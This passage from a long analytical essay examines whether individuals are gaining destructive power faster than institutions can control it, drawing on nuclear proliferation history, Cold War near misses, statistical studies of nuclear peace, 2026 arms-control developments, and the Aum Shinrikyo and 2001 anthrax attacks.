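- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it gets through at one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 90 per cent of the time. One missile should get through if ten attack, and a hundred should get through if a thousand attack. To stop them all, defenders would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Swarms of defensive drones might do better because they can hover and attack several targets in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure.

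They leave pathogens for later research, and the answer may depend on the kind of defence. A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, and nobody could prepare vaccines against every pathogen someone might design. Clean indoor air could protect against many airborne diseases at once, so complete coverage is easier to imagine. But a very large number of buildings would need it, and people would still infect one another elsewhere.

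Another problem with taking comfort from the software model is that it measures success by the average number of usable flaws, when sometimes one is enough. In the second-last row of the table, the average is below one, but the attacker still has a 99 per cent chance of knowing the single flaw that the defender missed. If one flaw could shut down a country's power grid, the defender would gain little until the search was almost complete. Automated tools might help by leading both sides to the same flaws, so that the attacker finds fewer that the defender has missed. But the simple model ignores the new flaws that programmers keep introducing as they write new code.

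Finding a software flaw also doesn't fix it everywhere, since hospitals and small companies may run old software for years. Covid-19 vaccines arrived within about a year, but many poor countries waited longer for enough doses. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that technologies have no fixed tendency to favour attackers or defenders, and that their effect depends largely on strategy and politics. It makes a partial exception for some defences against misuse of biotechnology and AI, but only if people plan and deploy them carefully. Defenders may well end up with the better technology but still suffer a disaster in the years before it reaches everyone.

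### Governments and societies can gain power too

Someone plotting an attack in 1950 could pay in cash, travel without a phone and walk past few cameras. Today it is much harder to avoid leaving records, and AI can search more of them than any police force could read. If institutions gain power from technology faster than individuals do, the gap between the harm individuals can do and institutions' ability to prevent it could be narrowing.

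Bostrom partly agrees. In a passage quoted in Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Bostrom says that a state making full use of existing technology could plausibly prevent a considerable share of the dangers he calls Type-1 vulnerabilities. He expects better surveillance technology to extend that protection greatly. His semi-anarchic default condition therefore reflects governments' choices as well as their capabilities.

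But surveillance works only if an attacker does something that others can notice and recognise as dangerous. Police have a good chance of stopping a plot that takes a year and needs unusual materials, but a poor chance if it takes a weekend and looks like ordinary research. Protection also varies between countries, and excellent policing in some would not stop a contagious disease released in another. Schneier worries about the least controlled person in the least controlled country, and fears that people might accept a police state and still be destroyed by someone.

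In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less emphasis on watching or stopping individuals. They argue that society should rely mainly on resilience, its capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of trying to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. They think restriction is hard to enforce, because the cost of building a system with a given ability keeps falling. They also think it is fragile, because a single leak can defeat the policy if safety depends on a handful of companies keeping their models secure.

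Their example of a fraudulent email shows why they doubt AI developers can prevent misuse by themselves. A polite message asking someone to open a document may be ordinary office work or the start of a theft, and the model writing it usually can't distinguish the two. An email filter or web browser can more easily catch the fraud because it can check where the message came from and where any link leads. These protections also work against criminals who write their own emails.

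This argument is strong when threats arrive often and do limited damage, because defenders can learn from each attack. It is weaker for a disease that could kill a billion people in the first attack, because much of the protection would have to be in place beforehand. It may also make sense to restrict access to the worst biological techniques, even if that only delays their spread while people build defences.

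Hanson is more worried about how governments respond to frightening stories. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he thinks very unlikely disasters could likewise make bad policy. For every extreme scenario that supports more government control, somebody can probably think of one that supports less. He also thinks policymakers responded badly to earlier warnings about nanotechnology. Hanson has worked on better government for decades, and he wants institutions that can gain the benefits of stronger governance with fewer of its drawbacks. He thinks Bostrom should have looked as hard for unfamiliar dangers in governance as for unfamiliar benefits.

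### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance remain weak. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a range, with many possible positions between them.

The central question for Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, is whether somebody will discover a "recipe for ruin". He defines this as a simple, cheap recipe that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. He says nobody knows of one today, so he agrees with the sceptics about the present, but he doesn't think that tells us much about the future.

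One of Nielsen's reasons is that nature has surprised experts before. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry, and he predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also calculates that the energy released by a one-kiloton nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Nuclear weapons are expensive because of the materials and work they require, not because of the amount of energy they release.

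He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would rarely see a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so someone who learned enough chemistry might set the whole surface alight with a little oxygen and a spark. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and he uses the example only to show that a civilisation could have a simple way to destroy itself and no reason to suspect it.

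Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on what people have done to prepare. A virus that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune. But Nielsen thinks there may be "dominant" recipes, which almost no preparation could defeat. People would have to avoid discovering them or prevent others from using them.

He thinks someone will probably find a recipe for ruin if present institutions continue, and that an AI far more capable than humans would make this happen sooner, but he admits that this opinion rests partly on intuition. In his view, physicists and chemists tend to take such dangers seriously because they have seen simple rules produce astonishing results, while economists tend to have stronger intuitions about scarcity and cost. Neither background settles the question. His caution is reasonable, but he gives stronger grounds for not ruling out a recipe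 than for expecting one.

### Denying the gap or denying the catastrophe

Sandberg's figures and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are evidence against the claim that the gap is widening, because they suggest that individuals have gained less power than their technology might lead us to expect. Better surveillance is also evidence against it, because it lets governments prevent a larger share of harm. Hanson asks for data, which doesn't settle whether the gap is widening but puts the burden of proof on those who say it is.

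Pinker's doubts about motive are different. Even if millions of people gained the power to cause a catastrophe, almost none of them might want to use it, and the danger would then be small despite the wide gap. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that powerful tools will spread, but they expect societies to limit the damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis can support either kind of objection, since better defences can prevent an attack or keep a successful one from becoming a catastrophe.

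One of these objections can therefore fail while the others hold. If AI turned out to make beginners competent weapon-makers, that would seriously weaken the argument from tacit knowledge, but we would know no more about how many beginners want to kill.

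## What the nuclear record since 1945 shows

Waltz and Mearsheimer argued mostly from deduction. Governments have had nuclear weapons for 81 years, long enough for historians and statisticians to check some of what the two men claimed. The record provides much more evidence about governments than about small groups, since only governments are known to have had the bomb.

### Who built the bomb

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nine have them today.

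| State | First test or weapon | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Used two bombs against Japan |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Russia took over the arsenal after 1991 |
| Britain | 1952 | |
| France | 1960 | |
| China | 1964 | |
| Israel | about 1967 | Has never confirmed its arsenal |
| India | 1974 | Tested again in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power |
| South Africa | about 1980 | Dismantled its weapons by 1991 |
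| Pakistan | about 1987 | First tested in 1998 |
| North Korea | 2006 | |

The dates for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan are estimates, because all three worked in secret. Waltz's count of seven in 1980 left out South Africa, whose programme hardly anyone outside the country could confirm. Six of the ten states had the bomb before 1970. Only North Korea has acquired it since 1990, and no state has done so in the past twenty years.

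President Kennedy feared that nuclear weapons would spread much faster than they did. Hannan, in *How we learned to stop worrying and love the Bomb*, quotes Kennedy's 1963 warning that by 1970 "there may be ten nuclear powers instead of four", and by 1975 fifteen or twenty. At the same press conference, Kennedy said there could be as many as 25 in the 1970s. There were six in 1970 and seven in 1975. But Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, so the low count doesn't prove that he misjudged the danger. Governments may have avoided it partly because they took such warnings seriously.

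Hannan, a British commentator, attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states to inability, claiming that 186 countries are technologically unable to make warheads. That figure must be too high, because South Africa has already made them, Japan has an enrichment plant and tonnes of separated plutonium, and Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium commercially. His claim that more countries have abandoned nuclear programmes than have finished them is better supported.

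### Who gave it up

South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Its white government made six simple uranium bombs while it was fighting Soviet-backed forces in Angola and had few allies. By the end of the 1980s Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was winding down, and President F. W. de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. He ordered the bombs dismantled and told the public only in 1993, after the work was finished. Some historians suspect that he also didn't want to hand the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress.

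Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined, and Kazakhstan had about 1,400. Moscow kept the launch codes, so the new governments couldn't readily fire them. All three had sent their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. Ukraine received reactor fuel and money, and in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders.

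Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Nobody can know whether a Ukrainian arsenal would have prevented the invasion, because Ukraine would first have had to take control of the warheads and pay to maintain them, against the wishes of both Washington and Moscow. But any government now considering a similar bargain will question whether it can rely on such a promise.

Many other countries stopped before they had a weapon. Sweden gave up in the 1960s after years of research, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil ended their rival programmes around 1990 and agreed to inspect each other. Iraq lost its programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and Libya gave up its own in 2003.

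### Why so few

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known explanation for why few countries have nuclear weapons. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to get them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they can import civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear states the treaty recognises promise to negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

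Few members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have pursued nuclear weapons, but that alone doesn't show that the treaty works, because a country that doesn't want the bomb has every reason to sign. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by estimating how inclined each state was to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty makes cheating riskier and lets a government that is abstaining prove it to its neighbours, but it doesn't stop a determined government. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran weapons programmes while they were members.

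American protection probably mattered more for the richest potential nuclear powers. West Germany and Japan could have built the bomb, but they relied on the United States to deter the Soviet Union. Britain and France also had American protection but built their own weapons, so an alliance isn't enough to stop a government that doubts its ally or wants the status of a nuclear power.

The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection from allies. In the mid-1970s it told South Korea that a nuclear programme would put the whole relationship at risk, and South Korea gave up plans to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Nicholas Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that people underrate such threats because they look only at the countries that were sanctioned. A government that depends on the United States tends to give in early or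 never start a programme, so sanctions are imposed mostly on governments that had little to lose.

Force has a mixed record. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons effort, according to *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011). Waltz had predicted this. A lost war followed by years of inspections ended the effort, and few governments would want to repeat that for every suspect country.

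Cost and difficulty explain a good deal of the nuclear record, but later successful programmes took longer than earlier ones, even though technology had improved. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans found that states that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, while the few successful later ones took about seventeen. He blames rulers who interfered with their scientists and ran their programmes badly, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's findings about biological weapons.

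These explanations cover different countries, but several depend on the United States. Its threats worked best on governments that needed its protection. If allies stop trusting that protection, they gain a reason to build the bomb, and Washington loses its main means of stopping them. The good record since 1970 may therefore be a poor guide to a period when American guarantees are in doubt.

### The Khan network

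Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that helped to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took the designs and a list of suppliers back to Pakistan, where he ran the plant that enriched uranium for the country's bombs. From the late 1980s he sold what he had learned. His partners included a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, engineers from Switzerland and Germany, and a factory in Malaysia that made precision parts. The people running the factory may not have known what the parts were for.

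Iran bought centrifuge designs and components from A. Q. Khan's network, and North Korea received centrifuges too. Libya ordered the most, including parts for about 10,000 centrifuges and a bomb design that originally came from China. In October 2003 American and allied officials had a German ship diverted to Italy and found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan confessed on television a few months later, and Pakistan's president pardoned him at once. Historians still disagree about how much Pakistan's army knew.

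Over about fifteen years, a few dozen people spread a technology that governments had tried for decades to keep to themselves. This is the strongest nuclear evidence for the claim that individuals can act faster than institutions can stop them. Yet every known customer was a state. After spending tens of millions of dollars, Libya still had no working enrichment plant, and Iran and North Korea needed many years and large workforces to make use of what they bought. Their network increased the number of states with the bomb or close to it, but it didn't give any private group the power to destroy a city.

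It might have done so if finished weapons or fissile material had been for sale. Buyers of designs and parts still had to do the hardest work themselves. A biological network that sold a live pathogen would leave its buyers much less to do.

### Safe or lucky

The two superpowers never fought each other directly on a large scale, which Waltz attributes to deterrence. Several incidents suggest that they also needed luck.

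During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb the Soviet missile sites and invade. They didn't know that Soviet forces on the island already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons they could use against an invasion. On 27 October, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped talk him out of it. Other witnesses remember the episode as less dramatic. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

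In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Petrov couldn't launch missiles himself, and his superiors would probably have waited for radar to confirm the attack. But they would have had only minutes to decide, in a year when both governments expected the worst of each other.

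Six weeks later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. An American intelligence review of 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without realising it. The historian Simon Miles (2020) disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, arguing that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was imminent.

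Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions in 1962 because they feared nuclear war. Defenders of deterrence can cite this as evidence that the system worked each time, since frightened people chose caution. But that fear doesn't explain why Arkhipov was on the submarine B-59 and not on one of the other three in the group.

How dangerous these incidents were matters far more than how many there were. If the Cold War had five serious scares and each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was 41 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was 5 per cent. Historians can't choose between those figures from the documents, which record only what people did and not what they would have done if something had gone slightly differently.

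A world of two powers wasn't reliably safe. The two years with the worst scares fell within the period that Waltz and Mearsheimer regarded as stable, and in one of them, 1983, the superpowers had secure forces, a hotline and twenty years of practice.

### Crises between other nuclear states

In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri river and killed about thirty men. China attacked a superpower while its own arsenal was still tiny, although Waltz expected weak nuclear states to be especially careful. That summer a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. China's leaders agreed to talks but were still frightened enough to leave Beijing in October. The episode supports Waltz in one respect, because both governments backed away once the danger was plain, but they did so only after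 seven months of fighting and threats.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year its soldiers had crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near the town of Kargil, above India's main supply road. India retook most of the heights in a war that killed around a thousand or more soldiers. India ordered its air force not to cross the line, although this made the fighting harder and led to more deaths. Pakistan withdrew after President Clinton pressed its prime minister. Pakistan's generals seem to have believed that nuclear weapons made it safe to fight a small war, and India's restraint suggests that the weapons also kept the war from growing.

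The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 went further. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Over the next three days they attacked each other with missiles and drones, and India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

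A handful of gunmen, using no unusual technology, had brought two nuclear states, India and Pakistan, into their most extensive exchange of air and missile strikes in decades. The case also shows how little attribution a government may need before it acts, since India retaliated on evidence that Pakistan rejected and most outsiders couldn't check.

None of these crises became nuclear, which gives some support to the view that new nuclear states can be stable. However, India stayed on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999, and in 2025 it struck well inside Pakistan. If each government concludes from surviving a crisis that it can safely go a little further next time, each success could make the next crisis more dangerous.

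### What the statistics can settle

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus tried to measure the effect of nuclear weapons on conflict. Using yearly data from 1885 to 2000, he compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons, controlling for factors such as distance, alliances and democracy. When both had them, war was far less likely, though smaller disputes remained common. When only one had them, disputes and war were both more likely. These results are close to what Bueno de Mesquita and Riker had predicted, and the many small disputes between nuclear-armed states fit the stability-instability paradox.

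In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) pointed out that earlier results implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, an implausible figure. The usual model can produce such a figure when a category contains no wars, because nothing then stops its estimate from growing without limit. When they reanalysed the question with methods better suited to rare events, they found that pairs of nuclear states did not differ significantly from other pairs in their risk of war.

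They also found that pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level disputes but not more wars. Their explanation is that a country's interests expand once it has the bomb, so it quarrels with more countries.

A finding of "no significant difference" may only reflect too few cases, so it doesn't show that nuclear weapons make no difference. By the dates in the table above, there were about 900 pair-years between nuclear states from 1949 to 2000, counting each pair once for every year in which both had the bomb. If, for illustration, an average pair of states starts a war once in 5,000 years, we should expect 0.18 wars among the nuclear pairs even with no effect from the bomb, and the chance of seeing none is 84 per cent. If these pairs were otherwise ten times as likely as average to go to war, the chance of seeing none would still be 17 per cent. Adding or removing a single war, such as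 Kargil, therefore changes the result completely.

Akisato Suzuki's later paper *Is More Better or Worse?* (2015) looked at the whole international system instead of pairs of states, using a machine-learning method to find which factors best predict how prone the system is to conflict. He found less conflict between states when there were more nuclear states, and no important effect from the arrival of a new one. That favours Waltz, but the evidence comes from a single world history, in which the number of nuclear states grew over the same decades as trade, international organisations and the number of democracies. Suzuki also warns that proliferation has other risks that his analysis leaves out.

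Aaron Clauset (2018) doubts that anyone can yet prove the risk of large wars has fallen. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, he modelled the timing and size of wars between 1823 and 2003 as a random process whose rate never changes. Such a process fairly often produces quiet stretches as long as the one since 1945. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

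### What the silence can prove

A simple calculation shows how much information there is in the absence of nuclear war. Suppose nuclear war breaks out at a constant average rate of *λ* per year. The chance of none in *n* years is then *e*^(−*λn*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a silence that long would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

*λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

| Period | Years | Upper bound on the yearly rate |
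|---|---|---|
| 1945–2026 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 1949–1991 | 43 | 7.0% |
| 1992–2026 | 35 | 8.6% |

An annual rate of nuclear war above 3.7 per cent is hard to reconcile with the record since 1945. But 3.7 per cent a year would still mean a war every 27 years on average, and the record is also consistent with one every 10,000 years. This upper limit applies to nuclear wars of any size, including those too small to be a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, so the rate of nuclear catastrophe can be no higher than the rate of nuclear war.

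The upper bound is higher for the years since 1991 than for the Cold War only because the period is shorter. We can't tell from the record which period was safer. If the true rate was 0.5 per cent a year during the Cold War and then rose tenfold to 5 per cent, there would still be a 17 per cent chance of no nuclear war between 1992 and 2026. The absence of nuclear war in those years is mild evidence against so large an increase, but almost no evidence about whether the risk doubled or halved.

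Those 35 years were also not a fair test of a multipolar world, because the United States had no equal for much of that time. If a world of three great powers began around 2015, it has lasted eleven years, and the upper bound on the annual risk after eleven quiet years is 27 per cent.

Making a best guess instead of setting a limit requires an additional assumption. Laplace's rule of succession initially treats every yearly probability from zero to one as equally likely. After 81 years without nuclear war, it gives about a 1.2 per cent chance of one in the next year and roughly even odds of another 81 years without one. Somebody who started out more confident in deterrence would get a lower figure, which would also be consistent with the data.

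Extinction would leave nobody to record it, and a war that leaves some survivors biases the record in the same way, but less strongly. Imagine ten copies of the world, nine of which have a nuclear war within 81 years that kills nine-tenths of the population. The peaceful world would then contain 53 per cent of all the people still alive, so more than half of them would see an unbroken peace even though the chance of war had been 90 per cent. If the wars killed only 15 per cent of the population, that share would fall to about 12 per cent.

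Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this effect the "anthropic shadow". Philosophers disagree about whether people should reason this way about their own existence. On either view, the record is better evidence about small nuclear wars than about the largest ones.

### Arsenals without limits

The conditions behind the record are changing. Kristensen and Korda put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of roughly 70,000 in the 1980s. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, to 9,745. About 4,012 of those were on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were ready to fire at short notice.

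China stores most of its roughly 620 warheads separately from its missiles, though Kristensen and Korda think it may have deployed up to 34 warheads. It now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and it is building an early-warning system. Together, the launchers and the warning system would let China fire before incoming warheads arrived. This would protect its ability to retaliate, but would also expose it to the kind of false alarm that Petrov faced. All nine nuclear states are modernising their forces, and SIPRI (2026) finds that governments are relying more on nuclear weapons after decades of trying to reduce their role.

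New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers each (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026). Its expiry also ended the official declarations that outsiders had used to check their estimates. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But when asked whether the two governments had agreed to keep to the old terms, the White House spokeswoman replied "Not to my knowledge" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends*).

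The United States wants China in the next treaty. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller, and TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* quotes its ambassador as saying the idea is neither "fair, reasonable or realistic". Russia has responded by asking for Britain and France to join as well. *Nuclear powers scramble for high ground after arms treaty expires* (Zamora, Kua and Lee, 2026) reports American estimates that China could have 1,000 warheads by 2030 and perhaps 1,500 by 2035.

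The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration contained no timetable and no plan for arms control talks, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), complains that Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing New START's limits while they negotiated. He also points out that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have held a regular dialogue since 2010 without concrete results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, which would be easier than a treaty because they would not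 have to agree on what counts as equal.

### The treaty and the war with Iran

The members of the NPT review it every few years. Their conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the American delegation insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear states' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. The treaty remains in force without an agreed document, so a failed conference matters mainly as a sign of how little the members trust the bargain.

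Iran is the harder test of institutional restraint. IAEA inspectors were at its nuclear sites almost every day until Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. The inspectors have not been able to return to the bombed sites since, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Most of the enrichment needed to make bomb material is already done, and by the agency's usual measure the uranium would be enough for about ten weapons.

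The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, which presumably set the programme back. But the IAEA is increasingly worried about another plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the agency inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it.

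It isn't yet clear whether force has prevented an Iranian bomb or made one more likely, but it has replaced a programme that inspectors could watch with one that they can't. Other governments may compare Iran with North Korea, which built nuclear weapons and hasn't been bombed. The comparison is somewhat misleading because North Korea could already devastate Seoul with conventional artillery, though leaders looking for a reason to build a bomb may overlook this.

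### Candidates for the bomb

In an August 2026 poll, taken shortly after President Trump ordered cuts to joint military exercises, 65 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) reports the poll, along with criticism of an American agreement that could let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium. The critics fear that the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Turkey would demand the same terms. By October Democratic senators were trying to block the agreement, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026).

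Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, has said that his country should move towards a nuclear capability of its own. Zerkalo.az's *Европа на пороге нового ядерного расчёта* cautions that this need not mean a Polish bomb. It could mean hosting American weapons or having more say in NATO's nuclear planning, and the president can't decide the matter alone. Speeches and polls in favour of the bomb don't necessarily lead to a weapons programme. South Korean support has been high for years without producing one, and any country that left the NPT would risk sanctions and the loss of its civilian fuel supply.

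Some governments are looking for a new protector instead. HK01's *沙特土耳其借巴基斯坦核傘自保 法國推「前沿威懾」爆核擴散隱憂* describes a pact that Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan signed in August 2026, under which an attack on one counts as an attack on all three. Its details are secret, so outsiders don't know whether Pakistan has promised to use nuclear weapons. France has offered to discuss a wider role for its arsenal, and eight European countries, including Germany and Poland, agreed to take part. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 15, 2026* (2026) adds that Finland has joined the initiative. The French president would still decide whether to fire.

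Such guarantees leave the number of nuclear states at nine but increase the number of quarrels that could involve those states. Scott Harold of the RAND Corporation, whom HK01 cites, thinks the guarantees may persuade some countries not to build nuclear weapons. He also warns that a guarantor with many partners is more likely to get drawn into a regional war, and that a partner who doubts the promise may build the bomb anyway. France built its own because Charles de Gaulle didn't believe that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris.

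## Whether small groups are gaining destructive power faster than institutions gain control

Hanson asked for data showing that individuals can do more harm than they used to. Nobody has yet produced it or measured how much of that harm governments could prevent. The available evidence consists of a few attacks, one large laboratory experiment with novices, tests of AI on simulated computer networks, and the rules governments have made so far.

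### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had more money and people than any other private group known to have tried to make biological weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a final world war was coming and that his followers would survive it. By the mid-1990s the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and some science graduates.

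Members of the sect had already murdered a lawyer and his family in 1989, and the sect began planning much larger attacks after voters rejected its candidates for parliament. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, it set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and started with biological weapons. It sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near the Imperial Palace, the parliament and American bases, but had made the toxin so crudely that it was harmless, and nobody noticed. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt. Scientists later found that the sect had grown a strain used to vaccinate animals.

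The sect had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, and attacked the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured in Tokyo. A catastrophe that met Bostrom's threshold would kill about 90 million times as many people as the Tokyo attack.

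Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), the main study of the sect. His team interviewed key members, some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Danzig thinks a trained chemist can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

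Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes from Aum's failure that biological terrorism may be far harder than many people had claimed. But this is one case, and a sect with a better microbiologist might have avoided some of the mistakes. Bleek points out in *CNS Issue Brief* that the failures did not deter Aum.

Institutional control of Aum Shinrikyo was weak, and the sect's own incompetence, more than the police, limited the damage it did. Japanese law gave recognised religions strong protection, and the sect worked on weapons for five years. After its attack in Matsumoto, suspicion fell on a local man whose wife was among the victims. The Chemical Weapons Convention has since brought in international inspectors, and no private group is known to have used chemical weapons much more effectively in the thirty years since the Tokyo attack. The record of attacks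 doesn't show that small groups' ability to use chemical weapons has grown faster than institutions' ability to stop them.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biological defence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, so no court tested the case against him.

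A panel of scientists later called the scientific evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", the Associated Press (2011) reported. The panel did not contradict the finding that Ivins was responsible. It had not reviewed the classified material, according to the National Academies' *Science alone does not establish source of anthrax used in 2001 mailings*.

If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, he had the years of practice, working laboratory and dangerous strain that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked, and the government had paid for all of it. Locks and background checks are designed mainly to keep outsiders away from pathogens, but Ivins had authorised access. After the attacks, the United States spent heavily on biological defence, which gave more people legitimate access to dangerous organisms.

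His aims seem to have been limited. Investigators thought he wanted to revive support for his work on an anthrax vaccine. Some of the letters told readers to take penicillin, which suggests he was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

So the sect was too incompetent to cause the mass death it wanted, and the more skilled attacker apparently didn't want mass death. These two cases fit Fridman's suggestion that people able to kill on a huge scale seldom want to, but they are far too few to establish it. The same pattern would appear if skill and the wish for mass death were both rare and unrelated, because most attackers would still have only one of them.

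The investigation also shows how slow attribution can be. It was the largest into a biological attack in American history, and investigators took about seven years to settle on Ivins. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later compensated. In the first weeks some American officials suspected Iraq, and retaliating on that suspicion would have meant attacking the wrong country.

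### A bet that nobody has settled

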